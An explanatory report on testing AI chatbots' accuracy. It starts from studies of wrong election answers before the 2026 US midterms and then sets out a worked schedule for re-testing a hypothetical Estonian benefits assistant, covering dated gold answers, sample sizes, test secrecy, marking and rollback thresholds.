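Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI products tested on questions that voters ask. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 races by late October.

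Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's coverage, reports that in October 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave voters in one Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, and which chatbot was used mattered more than which question was asked. Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so the gap between it and ChatGPT may come from search settings and instructions as much as from the model.

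McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic objected to the method because part of the test reached Claude through the developer interface, where some of the public app's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. If so, the objection makes little difference to Claude's score, but it would be serious wherever the two routes gave different answers. A developer interface leaves out the instructions, search tool and filters that the public product adds, and these can correct or cause errors. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October score may already be out of date.

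A second test shows how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems in 29% of chatbots' answers to general voting questions in English, about twice the nonprofit's 13.9%. More than half of those answers were only incomplete or unclear. Of all answers, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate, a combined rate close to the nonprofit's. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for election day.

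### A schedule for an Estonian benefits assistant

Suppose an Estonian benefits office runs a chat assistant that answers questions in Estonian about pensions and about child, housing, disability, sickness and unemployment benefits. The office and its figures for use, accuracy and staff time are invented. The assistant uses a commercial model and a tool that searches current statutes. It answers 10,000 questions a month, and 85% of its answers in the launch test were correct.

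The office should put every test question through the same chat window that the public uses. Four events trigger a test.

| Trigger | What the office tests | What it does after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Three months have passed | 340 repeated questions and 200 recent ones from users | Looks for the cause, such as an unannounced change by the model's supplier |
| New model version, instructions or search tool | Old and new versions on the same 340 questions, before the switch | Keeps the old version |
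| Amended rule | Every stored question that depends on the rule and 20 new ones, on the day the amendment takes effect | Corrects the statute library, or sends the topic to staff |
| Change in users' questions | 100 recent questions on the growing topic | Adds the topic to the test, or sends it to staff |

Testing every three months is a compromise. If an unnoticed change lowers accuracy by five points, the assistant gives 500 more wrong answers a month. A change just after a quarterly test would cause about 1,500 extra wrong answers before the next test. Monthly tests would cut that to 500 but triple the testing work.

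The office can detect changes in what users ask by sorting a random 400 questions by topic each month. If questions about unemployment benefit rise from 10% of the sample to 16%, the increase is larger than the five points or so that sampling error would normally produce. A wave of redundancies might cause it, and the new claimants may ask about rules that the launch test barely covered.

### Gold answers with start and end dates

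Suppose the income limit for a housing supplement rises from €600 to €700 a month on 1 January 2028. For a claimant who earns €650 a month, the gold answer on eligibility is "no" until 31 December 2027 and "yes" from the next day. The office stores both answers, each with its start date, end date and the section of law it is based on. When a test runs, a program picks the answer that was valid on the relevant date.

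The law that applies to a question isn't always the current one. A claimant may ask in February 2028 about a payment refused in November 2027, and the old limit still applies to that claim. Each test question therefore needs to include the date of the events, as the Thai and German legal tests do. Estonia's online state gazette, Riigi Teataja, publishes dated versions of statutes, which makes it easier to find the right version than it would be in many countries.

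A test without dates goes wrong faster than the change in individual sections suggests. In the original NitiBench, 2.3% of citations were out of date after two years. If an answer rests on three sections and each has that chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is

1 − (1 − 0.023)³ = 0.067

so about 6.7% of the answers would rest on outdated law. Suppose the assistant follows current law and the office never updates its gold answers. Its score would fall from 85% to about 79% although its answers were as good as before. That is a bigger fall than the five points the office is trying to detect.

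The 6.7% figure holds only if sections change independently. If parliament tends to amend all three at once, the share could be as low as 2.3%. Many amendments also change the wording without changing the answer. On the other hand, governments often adjust benefit amounts every year, so a benefits test may go out of date faster than a test on the Thai civil code.

The office should keep expired questions, because they now test whether the assistant has switched to the new rule. These tests can be small. If the assistant still gives the old income limit in four of 20 answers the day after the change, the office can tell without statistics that something is wrong with its library or search tool.

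### How many questions a round needs

For a quarterly test, the office wants to notice if accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. The necessary number of questions depends on whether it asks new ones each time. With new questions in every round, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 900 questions per round.

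Repeating the same questions needs far fewer, because hard questions are then equally hard in both rounds and only the answers that change matter. Let w be the share of answers that turn from right to wrong, and r the share that turn from wrong to right:

n = 7.84 × (w + r − (w − r)²) / (w − r)²

If 8% turn wrong and 3% turn right, accuracy falls by the same five points, and n = 7.84 × 0.1075 / 0.0025, or about 340.

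The saving shrinks as more answers change in both directions. Every row in this table describes a fall from 85% to 80%.

| Answers that turn wrong | Answers that turn right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 210 |
| 8% | 3% | 340 |
| 12% | 7% | 590 |
| 17% | 12% | 900 |

The last row assumes that the answers in the two rounds are unrelated, in which case reusing the same questions doesn't reduce how many are needed. The office can't know in advance which row applies, but before launch it can ask the unchanged assistant the same questions twice and count how many answers change by chance. If 5% change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, 340 questions will be too few.

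### Repeating questions and keeping them secret

A test question becomes less secret each time the office reuses it. The model's supplier receives the question and may store it. The office's own staff see which answers failed and may correct the search tool for exactly those questions. The score then rises, but people who ask other questions get the same service as before. For the same reason, the FDA asks device makers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

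Akarajaradwong and colleagues guard against this by keeping the Thai leaderboard's 500 cases secret, including their identification numbers, and running every model on them themselves. They have published another 498 cases and hold 672 more in reserve. The public files contain a "canary string", an unusual sequence of characters that lets AI developers find the files and filter them out of training data. This works only if developers look for the string. Testing a commercial model also sends the 500 secret questions to its supplier.

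The Estonian office can copy this structure with 1,170 questions. It publishes 150, so that outsiders can see what it asks and how it marks, keeps 340 for repeated use, and holds 680 in reserve. It assigns questions to the three parts at random. Each quarter it retires 85 of the repeated questions and replaces them from the reserve, which lasts two years. Only 255 questions carry over from one quarter to the next, so the smallest fall the office can reliably detect rises from about five points to about six.

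Random assignment also helps the office detect leaks, because new questions from the reserve should be about as hard as the old ones. If the assistant keeps scoring higher on the old questions, somebody has probably tuned it to them. With 85 new questions in a quarter, the office can detect only gaps of about nine points or larger, so it has to track the difference for a year or more to find smaller ones.

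When the office tests a new model version, it can avoid reusing questions altogether. The test needs 340 questions instead of 900 because both versions answer the same ones, and these can be questions that neither has seen. Writing gold answers for 340 new questions would take about 113 hours at 20 minutes each, which may be worthwhile before a change of supplier. Quarterly tests can't use new questions this way because the assistant as it was three months ago may no longer exist, leaving only its old answers to the old questions.

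A program can also generate some of the questions, which makes secrecy less important. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, generated pairs of CVs from 186 live job advertisements. They removed required qualifications from one CV, or added desirable ones, so they knew which candidate was better without asking a recruiter. They can repeat the test with new advertisements at any time. They checked 80 of the pairs by hand and removed four that had minor errors.

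A benefits office could do the same with claimants. A program draws an age, an income and a number of children, then applies the current rule to calculate the payment. When parliament changes the rule, the office edits one formula. But these questions cover only what a formula can decide, and they are tidier than the ones real claimants would type. Castleman and colleagues similarly warn that a model could pass their own test and still choose badly among real applicants.

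### Fresh questions and native-speaker marking

The 200 recent questions in each quarterly round show whether the stored test still resembles real use. The office should draw them at random from all conversations, because complaints over-represent unhappy users. Staff then remove names and other personal details, and a benefits specialist writes the gold answers. When a user has left out a fact that decides the case, as the participants in the Oxford study did, the right answer is to ask for it.

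With 200 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of plus or minus five points, so this part of the test is better for finding new kinds of question than for measuring small changes. Some users may write in Russian, which many people in Estonia speak, or mix Russian and Estonian. The office should report scores for these questions separately. Gardner describes significant gaps between chatbots' answers to English and Spanish questions about voting, and there is probably a gap between Estonian and Russian too.

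Two Estonian speakers mark each answer, and a third settles disagreements. General impressions are unreliable. The three people who judged Estonian customer-service dialogues for Chung and Freienthal agreed only modestly on coherence. It is better to ask the markers whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit, whether the amount and the deadline are right, whether the cited section is in force, and whether a reader could act on the Estonian text without misunderstanding it. They can then class an answer with one of these errors as harmful, incomplete or merely clumsy, which avoids the confusion between the two American voting tests.

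Markers who grow stricter over the year would make the assistant look worse. In each round, the office should therefore mix in 50 answers from the previous round without telling the markers which they are. Inconsistent marking also makes more answers appear to change. If it raised the share of changed answers from 11% to 20%, the test would need about 620 questions instead of 340.

A language model could sort the answers so that people read only the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest. The office would first have to check the model's judgments in Estonian against those of its own markers.

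### When to go back to the old version

The office needs to write down its thresholds before it sees any results, as the FDA expects of device makers. Otherwise the people who chose the new model will be tempted to explain away a bad score.

Suppose the office compares a new model version with the old one on 340 questions, and 37 answers change between right and wrong. If the versions were equally good, about half of the 37 would change in each direction. The usual test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

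z = (turned wrong − turned right) / √(turned wrong + turned right)

A z value above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. If 25 of 37 changes are for the worse and 12 are for the better, z is 13 / 6.08 = 2.14, so the office would keep the old version. If 24 are for the worse and 13 are for the better, z is 1.81 and the loss could be due to chance.

A result below the threshold doesn't prove that the new version is as good as the old. When the office has no urgent reason to switch, requiring evidence that the new version isn't much worse is more cautious. If the two versions are equally good and 11% of answers change, about 340 questions are enough to rule out a loss of five points. Ruling out a loss of three points takes about 960 questions, which is more than most public offices would mark for an update.

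Serious errors need a separate threshold, because an assistant can improve on average and still tell more people the wrong deadline. Suppose 2% of answers at launch contained an error that could cost a claimant money, or about seven in 340. If that rate stayed the same, 340 answers would contain 13 or more such errors only about one time in 50, so 13 is a reasonable limit. But if the rate doubled to 4%, the office would reach that limit only about 60% of the time, so it should also read every serious error, whatever the total.

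With four quarterly tests and two new versions a year, the office would get at least one false alarm in about one year out of seven. It would also miss a five-point fall in one test out of five, though a lasting fall would probably show up in the next quarter. After one bad quarterly score, the office should therefore run a second test with reserve questions before taking the assistant offline, unless the serious errors alone justify removing it.

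The office can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers it, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available. Going back helps only if the new version caused the problem. If the law has been amended, the old version may be just as wrong, and the office should instead correct the statute library or send the questions to staff.

### What the schedule costs, and what a smaller test would miss

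Assume that a specialist needs 20 minutes to write and check a gold answer, and that each of two markers needs five minutes per answer. The initial 1,170 questions then take 390 hours. A quarterly test takes 165 hours:

- 57 to mark the 340 repeated questions
- 100 to write and mark the 200 recent ones
- 8 to mark the 50 old answers again

Testing a new model version takes about 113 hours, because people mark the old and new versions' answers together. With two new versions a year, the yearly total after the first year is roughly 890 hours, or about half of a full-time job. Four quarterly tests with 900 new questions each would alone take 1,800 hours.

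The model's fees matter much less. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $1.74 per case on the Thai leaderboard, and at that rate the 540 questions in a quarterly test would cost about $940. An office could save more by reducing the marking, most obviously by using fewer questions.

A subset of 100 repeated questions would take 17 hours to mark, but it would reliably detect only falls of 11 points or more. With 100 new questions each time, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be about 16 points. A test of this size could catch a broken search tool or a disastrous supplier update, but not the five-point fall that adds 500 wrong answers a month. It might still be a sensible monthly check between the larger quarterly tests.

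Which questions the office drops also matters. A re-test is meant to find answers that turn from right to wrong, so it can detect a fall only if it includes questions that the assistant used to answer correctly. Removing questions that every version answers correctly hardly affects a ranking of models, but it makes a re-test less able to detect a fall.

NitiBench+ keeps its leaderboard affordable by using 29 or 30 cases from each of 17 areas of law. Equal shares ensure that small areas are included. For an office that wants to know how often its users get a wrong answer, it is better to choose questions in proportion to what people ask, or to weight the scores to match afterwards.

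A failure in one topic can be hard to see in the total. If the 340 questions are spread evenly over the office's six topics, each has about 57. If accuracy on disability benefit then drops from 85% to 65% while the other topics stay the same, the total falls by only 3.3 points, which the quarterly test would often miss. The office would find the failure if it looked at the changed answers topic by topic, because perhaps 13 answers on disability benefit would turn wrong and two would turn right, giving a z of 2.8. With 100 questions, each topic would have about 17, and the same failure might turn four answers wrong and one right, which could easily be chance.
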